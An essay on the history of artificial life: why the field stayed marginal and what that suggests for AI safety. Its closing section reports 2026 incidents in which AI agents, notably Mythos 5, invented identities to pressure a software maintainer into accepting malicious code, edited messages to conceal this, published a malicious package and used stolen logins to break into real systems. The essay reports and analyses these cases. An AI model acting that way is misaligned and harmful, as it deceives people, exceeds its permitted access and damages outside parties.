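Hyperagents (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets an agent edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes the result as "fully open-ended" and reports improvements in several domains, though such a system still needs someone to supply the tests. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) uses AI models that can process images to try to replicate Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's group where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Artificial life researchers are still working on small abstract worlds. *Hash Chemistry* (2026), for example, looks for minimal models in which evolution makes things more complex.

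### How far this is a revival

The idea of open-ended evolution did not have to be rediscovered, because people who had worked on it in artificial life took jobs in AI laboratories. Stanley, one of these people, wrote an overview of open-ended evolution with Bedau, Packard, Ikegami and Rasmussen. In 2017 the field's international society gave its paper-of-the-decade award to NEAT, his method for evolving neural networks. Lana Sinapayen, a researcher on the society's board, wrote an introduction to artificial life for AI enthusiasts in The Gradient in 2019. She described Stanley, then at Uber, as a respected member of the artificial life community.

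Machine-learning papers on open-endedness generally acknowledge where the idea came from. Wang and colleagues credit "a small community within the field of artificial life" with studying it for years, and Hughes and colleagues cite Bedau's papers from the 1990s. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), on cellular automata whose rules are small neural networks, cites Bedau and Packard's first paper on activity and a paper from the 2025 artificial life conference in Kyoto. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) cites the Automated Search for Artificial Life and work from the journal *Artificial Life*. But these papers are all about open-endedness or lifelike systems, so they are the ones most likely to cite the field, and they are weak evidence of whether the rest of machine learning does.

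In *From Text to Life*, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that wider influence by counting papers that incorporate lifelike properties at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They took the count as a sign that AI researchers were increasingly embracing ideas from artificial life. The count is weak evidence at best, because NeurIPS has grown several times over, so the number of papers on almost any subject has gone up. A paper on cooperating agents or evolved programs may also have taken its idea from game theory or evolutionary computation rather than from artificial life.

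Deep learning was slower to influence artificial life. Nisioti and colleagues found only one paper on large language models among the 142 contributions accepted at the 2023 artificial life conference. By the Kyoto conference two years later, AI companies were providing speakers and sponsorship. Most of the AI researchers who attend already work on open-endedness, and there is no evidence that many others have followed.

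These projects differ more in their aims than in their methods. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ask how life could begin, an old question in the field, and the Automated Search looks for "life as it could be". Wang and colleagues were interested in evolution because it is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence, and Hughes and colleagues want superhuman AI. Both of these last two groups treat the biosphere as evidence that a method works. Bedau and Packard had wanted to know what the biosphere has that Echo lacks, and building a better coding agent does not answer that question.

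Sinapayen expected AI and artificial life to merge, because she thought AI was impossible without artificial life first. She also thought she saw the first signs of a new "AI winter", in which money and confidence would dry up and AI researchers would turn to artificial life for ideas. AI boomed instead, and the large language models that followed learned from human writing without anyone making artificial life first. AI researchers still turned to artificial life for ideas.

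Nisioti and colleagues ask whether agents built on these models might themselves be a form of artificial life. They also observe that a language model does nothing between requests, whereas an organism that stops its internal activity is dead. This counts against the idea, at least for the models of 2024. The background processes in *OpenLife* partly address that objection, though its creators claim only a "partial" link between the agents and the resources they depend on.

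## Explanations for why the field stayed at the margin

Artificial life has few academic posts, almost no dedicated funding and few regular readers in older disciplines. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the field is compared with.

### Marginal compared with what?

The field looks least successful when judged by its founders' hopes. Farmer and Belin wrote in 1991 that the arrival of artificial life would be "the most significant historical event since the emergence of human beings". Holme and Tsvetkova quote the passage and say it reminded them of today's debates about conscious language models. They find that thirty years later the field still studies similar questions, mostly on computers, and is "somewhat more modest" in its predictions. Hardly any science would look successful by Farmer and Belin's standard, and the deadline they gave is still at least fifteen years away.

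The field has not shrunk since the early 1990s, and its conference draws slightly more people than in 1990, but computer science and biology have grown enormously. In *The death of artificial life*, an essay on her website, Adina Levin (2002) wrote that the field seemed "to have returned to the margins". She also described its founders as having worked at the margins before they joined forces, so "stayed" is probably more accurate than "returned".

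Artificial life has done reasonably well for a small interdisciplinary field. Many of its researchers trace it back to cybernetics, which broke up in the 1950s. According to Lars Risan's *Artificial Life: A Technoscience Leaving Modernity?* (1997), an anthropologist's study of the Sussex group, social scientists took cybernetics into family therapy, engineers used it to build thermostats and guided missiles, and artificial intelligence researchers dropped its interest in whole systems in favour of formal logic. Artificial life, by contrast, has kept its name and meetings for almost forty years and its journal for more than thirty. It is still smaller than evolutionary computation, its closest neighbour.

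The field is therefore marginal, but "marginalization" also suggests that somebody pushed it there. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn described how scientists do this to rivals. His *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) defines boundary work as attributing selected characteristics to science to mark other activities as "non-science". One of his cases is phrenology, the practice of judging character from bumps on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists accused the phrenologist George Combe of mixing science with religion, keeping his theories too vague to test and preferring popular opinion to that of experts. The university denied Combe a chair, and he could not get a phrenology section in the British Association. Physiological psychologists later took over some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a scientist.

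Artificial life's history partly resembles this. Maynard Smith drew a boundary against complexity research when he called it "fact-free science", artificial life researchers had support in the popular press, and other fields adopted some of their methods. But biologists did not shut them out as the anatomists shut out Combe. *Nature* published the Avida experiments, and NSF funded BEACON. Maynard Smith himself spoke at a conference on adaptive behaviour that the Sussex group organised in Brighton in 1994. Few other biologists came, and their indifference was harder to argue with than hostility would have been. When someone there asked for more biologists, an organiser of the previous meeting said something like "Biologists don't care about our work", and added that several he knew of had found "good excuses" for declining.

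The sharpest boundary work Risan saw came from inside the field. He spent eight months at Sussex in 1994 and heard a talk that made much the same case as Miller's paper. The speaker's slide contrasted "real science" with computer science and listed the goal of computer science as "speed & money". One roboticist told Risan that he avoided the problem "by claiming I'm an engineer". Another researcher said that joining mainstream science was a lost cause, and that they were really doing a kind of art but would have to call it engineering to keep their funding. Risan thought this researcher was exaggerating to start an argument.

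Gieryn found similar shifts in the speeches of John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who wanted public money for science. Tyndall presented science as useful when he compared it with religion and as pure when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, because science is both useful and pure. The Sussex group likewise both built robots and tried to understand animals. Tyndall's two descriptions seem to have helped his cause, since scientists gained posts and money in the decades after his death. The Sussex group's two descriptions probably made it less clear to biologists and funders which results to expect.

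### Promises that were too large

Miller warned in 1995 that wild promises would make the field a historical curiosity, and Cowan and Horgan also complained of exaggeration. If exaggeration were the main reason the field stayed at the margin, other fields that promised as much should have stayed there too, and funders should have left once the promises failed.

Artificial intelligence researchers made equally large promises and repeatedly fell short, yet their field is now among the best funded in the world. Synthetic biologists won large sums from ExxonMobil by making a promise about algae. Nobody has published grant records showing that funders abandoned artificial life after a disappointment.

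Researchers also seem to have made the larger promises mainly because they believed them, not to sell the field. In *What Was Life?* (2011), the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich looks back on his fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute in the 1990s. Larry Yaeger told him that there might be an information-based measure of how alive something is. Helmreich found that many researchers regarded the pattern of life as immortal, and that for some this was a kind of spirituality. His earlier book, *Silicon Second Nature*, argues that they tended to see themselves as masculine gods of the worlds they made. Ray, one of the people he studied, complained that Helmreich had forced his subjects into a political template. The interviews are better evidence of what the researchers believed than Helmreich's interpretation is.

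The promises mattered most because they set the standard for success. Rennard wrote that nearly twenty years after the field began, strong artificial life had "no nearer solution". If the field had promised only better flocking models and a few new optimisation methods, those two decades would have counted as a success.

### Weak methods and too little contact with data

Maynard Smith, Miller and several speakers at the Prague workshop blamed the way artificial life researchers worked, and many of those researchers agreed. Most of the people Risan asked about the "real science" talk basically accepted its criticism, and doctoral students tried to read more biology and bring biological debates into their dissertations. In the 1995 European conference proceedings, the editors wrote that the field's survival was "highly related to the presence of people from biology".

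But the field also rewarded work that did not help biologists. Helmreich watched Sims present his block creatures at MIT in 1994, and the audience laughed with pleasure when the creatures failed at their tasks. Helmreich thought the talk persuaded people because they could see the creatures move, and that computer code would not have had the same effect. Researchers at Sussex evolved a population of 30 robot controllers, and after about 15 generations they had a robot that steered towards a white triangle and not a white rectangle. They worked out, unit by unit, how the winning network did this. One roboticist expected future controllers to be too complicated for anyone to analyse, and Risan thought the roboticist would consider a robot with one that complicated a success. Such a robot might satisfy an engineer, but a biologist would learn nothing about animals from it.

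Avida is the best test of whether weak methods kept the field at the margin. It had a lot in common with Ray's program, but Adami's group added controls and replicates, worked with a well-known biologist, and published in *Nature*. This is good evidence that method affected how biologists received the work, but much weaker evidence that better methods would have brought the whole field into the mainstream. Few biologists adopted Avida, and its users now call their subject "digital evolution".

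Poor methods also cannot explain the field's standing outside biology. Film studios used Reynolds's simulated flocks even though he had not compared them with starlings.

### Molecular biology found more surprising things

Luis Rocha, who has published in *Artificial Life*, offers a different explanation in his lecture notes for Binghamton University (2023). Langton expected life's general principles to come from building life as it could be. Rocha points out that biologists have since found stranger things than artificial life researchers ever invented:

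- About 8 per cent of human DNA comes from ancient retroviruses, more than the share that codes for proteins.
- Bacteria have passed some of their DNA to flies.
- Mice can live without certain stretches of DNA that are so similar across species that biologists assumed they must be essential.
- RNA that codes for no protein helps to control development.

He grants that biologists have far more money and people, and that the leading journals in the two fields differ tenfold in impact factor. But he also blames the models. Their designers usually fix in advance what each gene does, often a single computer operation, so only combinations of genes can produce anything unexpected. The designers treat a gene mainly as something an organism inherits, whereas molecular biologists also study how genes switch one another on and off during an organism's life. Researchers could not discover most of the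 items on the list with such a model, because it has no parts that could behave that way.

Rocha's warning from history concerns the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who expected the molecule of heredity to both store information and drive chemical reactions. Researchers who followed him looked for something active, such as a protein. DNA seemed too inert, though its inertness makes it a good memory. Rocha concludes that a science of life as it could be will rest on what scientists *think* life is. But Schrödinger published the idea in 1944, the year Oswald Avery's group identified DNA as the carrier of heredity, so his theory could have delayed the acceptance of their discovery but not the discovery itself. Theory did get ahead of biology once, in von Neumann's work on self-reproduction, some forty years before the Los Alamos workshop.

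Rocha also asks what anyone can do with digital organisms that they cannot do with real bacteria. In 2007, for example, biologists measured the rate of beneficial mutations in *E. coli* and found it much higher than they had expected. One answer is that in Avida, Lenski's team could trace every step that led to EQU and test whether a given mutation had been necessary. But this advantage narrows as biologists get better at reading and editing genomes.

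Helmreich makes a related point from his later work with marine biologists. Microbes pass genes directly to one another, not just to their offspring, so the history of life looks more like a net than a tree. He concludes that genome research discredited artificial life's belief that life is pure form. That seems too strong, because a programmer can let digital organisms swap genes. The finding undermines particular models more than the idea behind them.

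The rise of genomics cannot explain biologists' initial indifference, because they were already staying away from artificial life conferences in 1992 and 1994, before anyone had sequenced the genome of a free-living organism. It better explains why they never changed their minds and why some researchers left the field. Levin notes that Ray went from Tierra to studying genome databases, which by then seemed more interesting than "an artificial world of assembly language parasites".

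### No customer and no agreed test

Nobody seems to have argued at length that artificial life lacked users, though Hayles found that scientists often asked what good the field was.

The field's branches can be compared because they began with the same promises, the same founder and much the same methods. The work prospered where people outside the field had a use for the results. Film studios bought flocking simulations, companies needed shorter routes, and householders bought robot vacuum cleaners. Nobody outside needed a general theory of life or a new form of life in a computer, and that research stayed small. The comparison is imperfect, since the useful branches may simply have been easier.

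The field also lacked an agreed test of success. The engineers who simulated ants could compare the length of their routes with the best published ones, but someone who builds a lifelike system has no such number to report. Sinapayen argues that if current definitions of life were productive enough, people would already have built artificial life and agreed to call it alive. Bedau and Packard's activity statistics came closest to a shared benchmark, but Maley's toy model largely satisfied them, so a good score did not show that a system had what people were looking for.

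Astrobiology, the search for life beyond Earth, is the best counterexample. Like artificial life researchers, astrobiologists have only one example of life and nothing to sell. But they can study meteorites and the light from distant planets' atmospheres, and NASA funds them because it needs to know what its missions should look for. A field can survive without customers if a large institution needs its answers. The Santa Fe Institute gave artificial life a home for about a decade, but a small private institute could not support the field as NASA supports astrobiology.

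### Useful parts that left under other names

Levin's essay is the clearest statement of this explanation. She reviews the properties that researchers had added to von Neumann's pond machine, such as growth, evolution, flocking and parasites, and finds real progress on most of them. She reports that the work had moved into practical uses. People were using cellular automata to model epidemics and forest fires, and companies were selling software based on genetic algorithms. Computer graphics had adopted methods for simulating plants and animals, and the 1997 Mars rover used ideas from Brooks's group. The question of whether any of this was alive had "retreated to the domain of philosophy". She compares the field to alchemy, which taught people a good deal of chemistry although nobody found the elixir of life.

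She was right about where the methods were in use, but some of them had started outside artificial life. Genetic algorithms were older than the field, and Reynolds first published his flocking simulation at a graphics conference. Counting these as losses overstates how many methods artificial life had of its own in 1990.

Synthetic biology attracted people and money with an approach similar to artificial life's, but applied to real cells. In her essay *Analysis: Synthesis*, the anthropologist Sophia Roosth describes engineers and computer scientists who gathered at MIT from 2003 and called themselves synthetic biologists. They believed that making living things would teach them more than experimenting on existing ones, and Roosth notes the resemblance to Langton's reasoning. They may not have got the idea from him, since engineers have often thought that building something is the way to understand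 it.

Absorption into other fields describes what happened to artificial life better than it explains it. Statistics has kept its own departments even though other fields use its methods, so sharing methods doesn't by itself explain why artificial life lost its researchers. An explanation has to show why they had better reasons to leave than to stay. Those reasons involve the users of the field's work, discussed above, and the academic posts open to its researchers, discussed next.

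### A problem too hard for the time

Levin thought the retreat happened because researchers had modelled the features of life one by one and made little progress in combining them. Stepney gave the same explanation in 2025. On this view, the field stayed small because nobody could solve its central problem, which was to make something that lives or keeps evolving.

The field has not solved its central problem, but the reason is less clear. If slow computers were the main obstacle, faster ones should have helped, and sometimes they did. POET needed hundreds of processor cores, and the Automated Search for Artificial Life relies on an image model that nobody could have built in 1991.

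Other recent work would have been more feasible in the 1990s. The soup in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw self-copying programs arise contained 131,072 programs of 64 bytes. If each program meets one partner per round, 16,000 rounds make about a billion meetings. Running through each joined pair of 128 bytes once would take about 134 billion steps. By Ray's figures, his laptop ran about 12 million Tierra steps an hour, so a single run would have taken about fifteen months, and longer if the programs contained loops. This estimate is rough because the two machine languages differ, but it suggests that the experiment was impractical for one biologist with a laptop and possible for a group with a supercomputer. Not having thought of the experiment was probably as much of an obstacle as the lack of computing power.

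Today's computers have not produced undisputed open-ended evolution either, so part of the obstacle is that nobody knows what ingredients are missing.

A hard central problem does not by itself keep a field small. Physicists have worked on fusion power for seventy years with large budgets, and AI researchers pursued general intelligence for decades before they came close to it. Those fields had partial results that people valued, or a goal that governments wanted enough to wait for.

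### Weak institutions and Langton's departure

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross studied how groups of researchers change what their colleagues do. *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, their 2005 paper, compares them to social movements. Such a group has a more or less coherent programme, which others in the field dispute, and it organises to get posts, money and attention for it. MIRI's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), an interview published by an AI safety institute in California, lists four conditions that make such a movement likelier to arise or succeed. Artificial life met them unevenly:

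1. *Well-regarded people have a complaint about their field.* Langton's circle objected to biology's dependence on a single example of life, but few of them were established biologists. The complaint at Sussex was a different one, against what researchers there called "Good Old-Fashioned AI", which treated thinking as logical operations on symbols.
2. *The movement has access to money, jobs and prestige.* The Santa Fe Institute supplied some prestige. No university supplied a department.
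3. *It has places where members can spend time with possible recruits.* Sussex was one, with three core researchers and between 10 and 20 doctoral students who took some part in the work. There were only a few others.
4. *Its members present their ideas in terms that matter to people in the field they want to change.* At Sussex they did. Their claim that thinking depends on having a body answered a live dispute in cognitive science, and Rocha names cognition as the area where artificial life has succeeded most. Biologists did not have a dispute that "life as it could be" would settle.

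Applying Frickel and Gross's conditions to artificial life is most useful for showing the difference between Langton's circle and Sussex. They were two movements within the field with different opponents, and the one that joined an existing argument had more influence. However, Frickel and Gross offered their conditions as a starting point drawn from case studies, and it is easy to fit such a list to a case whose outcome is already known.

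Takashi Ikegami's laboratory in Tokyo shows the strengths and weaknesses of relying on a few local groups. *Parallax Machines* (Lindegaard 2020), an ethnography based on about seven months there, describes some fifteen members held together by their admiration for Ikegami. They called him a "pioneer" and a "genius" and saw themselves as rebels against "normal science". This helps recruit students who are dissatisfied with conventional research, but it has little appeal to the conventional scientists who decide on most posts.

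The field did not decline after Langton left, as it should have if it had depended on him, and by Sayama's count the phrase "artificial life" had already peaked in print in 1997. The shortage of posts is a more serious explanation, because it drove away people the field had already trained, but it is partly an effect of the lack of demand. Some of the field's leaders had also said that they did not want it to become a discipline, so nobody organised a serious campaign to make it one.

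### Which explanations count for most

The lack of outside demand is the strongest explanation, because it distinguishes the parts of the field that prospered from those that did not and fits the comparison with astrobiology. The difficulty of the central problem comes second. A convincing new form of life would have brought in biologists, money and students whatever the field's other faults, but a hard problem holds a field back mainly when nobody values the intermediate results.

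Weak methods come third among the explanations, and the rise of molecular biology fourth. Both explain why biologists in particular were indifferent, though weak methods mattered from the start and molecular biology only from the late 1990s. They also reinforced each other, since a biologist with a new genome to study had even less reason to read about a simulation that did not start from an observation.

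The shortage of posts made all these problems worse but probably caused few of them. The oversized promises rank last among the causes, although they do much to explain why people describe the field as a disappointment. Langton's departure explains almost nothing. Absorption does not belong in the ranking because it was a result of other fields having uses for artificial life's methods while artificial life lacked the posts to keep that work in the field.

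This order rests on a few comparisons and could change with better evidence. Nobody seems to have mapped the field's influence. *Cities as they could be* (2020), a study of artificial life and urban research, found no earlier large-scale attempt to map artificial life through its literature, and its data cover only papers that also concern cities. A year-by-year citation map of the whole field would show whether biologists once cited artificial life and stopped when genome data became available, which would favour Rocha's explanation, or never cited it much, which would favour Maynard Smith's.

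Referees' reports on rejected grant applications would help even more, because they would show whether reviewers objected to exaggerated claims, poor methods or results that had no use. Such records are hard to get. When the British research council that funded the Sussex robots visited, the researchers did not invite Risan to the meeting, and he sensed that they did not want an observer there.

Following the careers of the doctoral students of the 1990s and asking them why they left would also help. If most had wanted to stay but found no posts, institutions would deserve a higher place in the order above. If most had found more interesting problems elsewhere, the order would stand. Frickel wanted researchers to compare many movements instead of adding further single cases. The obvious comparisons for artificial life include evolutionary computation, astrobiology and synthetic biology, which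 faced some of the same difficulties and fared better.

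## What the history does and does not suggest for AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Much of it began outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces it to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Yudkowsky and his readers warned that machines more capable than people might escape human control and destroy humanity, long before anyone could build such a machine. They argued on their own web forums, chiefly LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Their money came from a few donors, many connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good by giving. Until quite recently most academics regarded them as "very fringe", according to David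 Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Like early AI safety researchers, artificial life researchers in 1987 made a bold claim about machines and faced sceptics in neighbouring fields. AI safety started worse off in one respect, because Yudkowsky had no example of a machine cleverer than people, whereas Langton already had one example of life and wanted a second.

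### What academics make of it

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) calls the AI safety field an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. It describes four activities that sustain this community: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Its opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. Artificial life also had popular books, but someone drawn in by reading Levy in 1992 had almost no jobs in the field to apply for.

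In a July 2023 article in Science, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical agenda of AI safety was inadequate. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They also noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Maynard Smith had doubted that complexity research had anything to tell biologists, whereas Lazar and Nelson were arguing about who should set the priorities of a field that governments had already begun to fund. The UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models.

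The published research looks much less exotic than the forums. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, chosen from nearly 2,800 that they found by searching two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work and following citations. Most dealt with practical problems. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, and only a few papers discussed human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues older engineering work on safe aircraft and medicines. They warned that presenting it as a project about extinction drives away people who would otherwise help.

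Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms partly produced this result. They looked for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many ordinary machine learning papers. They acknowledge leaving out the forums, and their search stopped at November 2023. Ahmed and colleagues studied a community, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied papers selected by words in their titles and abstracts, so both descriptions can be accurate.

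In a larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics, which has concentrated on injustice and harm that AI already causes. They took the AI ethics papers from the complete proceedings of two conferences, but they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they gathered those papers from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. Artificial life has its own yearly conference and journal. By that measure it is better established than AI safety, which supports the view that a field's own institutions do little to determine its influence.

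Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe disputes between the two camps over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. But the camps share many concerns, including transparency and reproducibility, and machine-learning researchers have become friendlier to AI safety. In a 2016 survey, 47 per cent of them wanted it to have higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a significant rise since then, though the two surveys may have defined AI safety differently. Only 3 per cent of respondents to the later survey were completely unfamiliar with the subject. Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Artificial life never had a comparable influx of biologists.

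### Does AI safety have facts?

Maynard Smith's complaint would once have applied to AI safety, whose early theorists often reasoned about ideal agents that always chose whatever best served a fixed goal. Rocha had warned that a science of life as it could be would rest on what scientists think life is, and AI safety faced the same danger. The general-purpose systems that arrived were language models trained on human writing. They gave AI safety researchers something to experiment on, whereas discoveries in molecular biology had drawn attention away from artificial life's models.

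In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running tests in which AI agents had to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

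In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI wrote that this kind of deception, used as a means to a goal, had been "largely theoretical" until recently.

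AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off filters against misuse. It had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted way to solve the task. The prompt errors cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even with the right instructions. But AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

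In July Anthropic said that these cases were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. To test that explanation, it re-ran Mythos 5 from particular points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Lenski's team had used a similar method in Avida when they reversed one mutation to find out whether EQU had depended on it. Mythos 5 usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies, which saw the same outputs one at a time without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. In September Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

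It is still unclear, however, what a simulation can show about the world. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Nobody knows how far the lower rate would hold on the real internet. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem, and the company says that how to build tests that represent real use is an open research question.

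Even so, the gap is narrower than the one artificial life researchers faced. These tests run the program that people want to know about, and only its surroundings are artificial. A Tierran organism, by contrast, was not a sample of any living thing outside the computer.

Researchers can also read too much into facts. A team quoted in Transformer compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago. They feared that a small, close group of worried researchers would over-interpret what they saw, much as Cowan had feared at Santa Fe. The same caution applies to the 2026 incidents, in which systems harmed outsiders while pursuing a task that somebody had set. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four advanced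 models and found no confirmed case of one sabotaging safety research. The evidence therefore supports a smaller claim than that machines turn against people.

Some observers doubted the companies' motives. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the July disclosure reflected real worry or was marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of beating OpenAI. The marketing explanation became harder to defend in September, when Anthropic replaced a mild account of its models with a less favorable one. It also fits AISI poorly, since AISI had no product to sell.

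### Who wants the results

Lack of outside demand best explains why much of artificial life stayed small, and it is also where the field differs most from AI safety. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced new safety practices and slowed the release of its forthcoming model Astra after finding that the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Artificial life has probably never produced a result that made a company hold back a product.

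Governments also fund alignment research. In February 2026 AISI announced grants for 60 projects, from a fund that had reached £27 million. That is still less than NSF gave BEACON, but artificial life itself got little of BEACON's money.

Laws create a kind of demand for AI safety work that artificial life never had. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three laws together a de facto national standard because developers operate in all three states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules.

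Illinois went furthest by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The law therefore creates jobs for people trained in frontier model safety, which no university department or research council did for people trained in artificial life.

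The auditors will have a modest task. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), they will compare a company's conduct with the safety framework the company wrote for itself. Experts still dispute how to measure safety, and some companies' published promises are too vague to audit. New York's legislators passed an audit rule, then removed it after negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that there were no certified auditors, methods or standards yet. Artificial life had a similar weakness, because it had no agreed test of success. A law can create demand for audits before anyone knows how to do a good one, and companies may then pay for audits that reveal little about their models.

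The reporting rules have a similar gap. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours when an incident involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or when a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-ins that Anthropic and AISI investigated were serious, but they probably would not have met those criteria.

A paying customer can also harm a field. AI companies own the systems that safety researchers study, employ many of the researchers, can decide what outsiders see, and could lose sales over bad findings. NASA funds astrobiologists, but it does not own the planets they study or lose sales over what they find. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily while the company had no plans to release it. Academics cannot study such a model unless the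 company lets them. Illinois will require large developers to send a state agency regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the summaries will be confidential.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked the company's papers for unflattering implications, which discouraged people from starting some projects at all. Another said that it was much easier to publish good news about AI than bad. Company priorities also change. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, whose purpose was to ensure that very general AI benefits everyone. Competition adds to the pressure. When Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks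 within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

### A warning instead of a promise

Artificial life's largest claims were promises, while AI safety's largest claim is a warning. Both went beyond the evidence, but people judge them differently. If nobody creates life in a computer by 2041, Farmer and Belin's forecast will look premature, with no further consequences. If the warning about AI is right, ignoring it could be disastrous, so a government may reasonably act on a modest probability of harm, an argument Langton could not have made for artificial life.

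A warning has its own disadvantages. If no disaster happens, critics can say that the danger was imaginary and supporters can say that precautions worked, and it may be impossible to tell who is right. Warnings also attract commercial opposition. Technology lobby groups fought the Illinois bill, whereas nobody had a commercial reason to oppose a theory of life. Some researchers expect AI to transform or destroy society within a few years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect this may feel they can't be "standing around writing". If those years pass without such a change, they will have lost credibility and written fewer papers.

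AI companies use the warning too. Transformer describes company leaders who say their technology could be catastrophic and then say they must build it quickly, before less responsible people do. Artificial life's claims grew as journalists retold them, but unlike these leaders, the journalists weren't selling what they described.

People still dispute whether AI poses an existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, cites essays with titles such as *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. People also disagree about what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the simple view, on which any project to reduce harm from AI counts, conflicts with how many researchers and organisations in the field talk about AI safety. This disagreement has been less of an obstacle than the one over life,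 because researchers needed some account of life to show that a program was alive, while Illinois legislators could write a law without a theory of safety. Under their statute, catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways. One of these is evading the control of its developer or user, which is the field's oldest worry.

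Inman Harvey, who had opposed making artificial life a discipline, joined this argument near the end of his life. Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, credits cybernetics and artificial life with the approach that led to deep learning. But he says people have nearly always used AI to make tools, which have no motivations. He concludes that any risk of "robots taking over" is the fault of human users, because "the robots could not care less".

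The 2026 incidents support his premise better than his conclusion. The agents seem to have had no aim except the task that people gave them, as he would have expected. Yet no user asked Mythos 5 to invent fake people or break into a security company. Developers and testers share responsibility with users, since they trained the model and left its internet access open. AI safety researchers also fear the kind of system he describes, one that does not care about the people in its way. Harvey's argument also implies that the risk would change if somebody gave machines motivations of their own, as some artificial life researchers would like to do.

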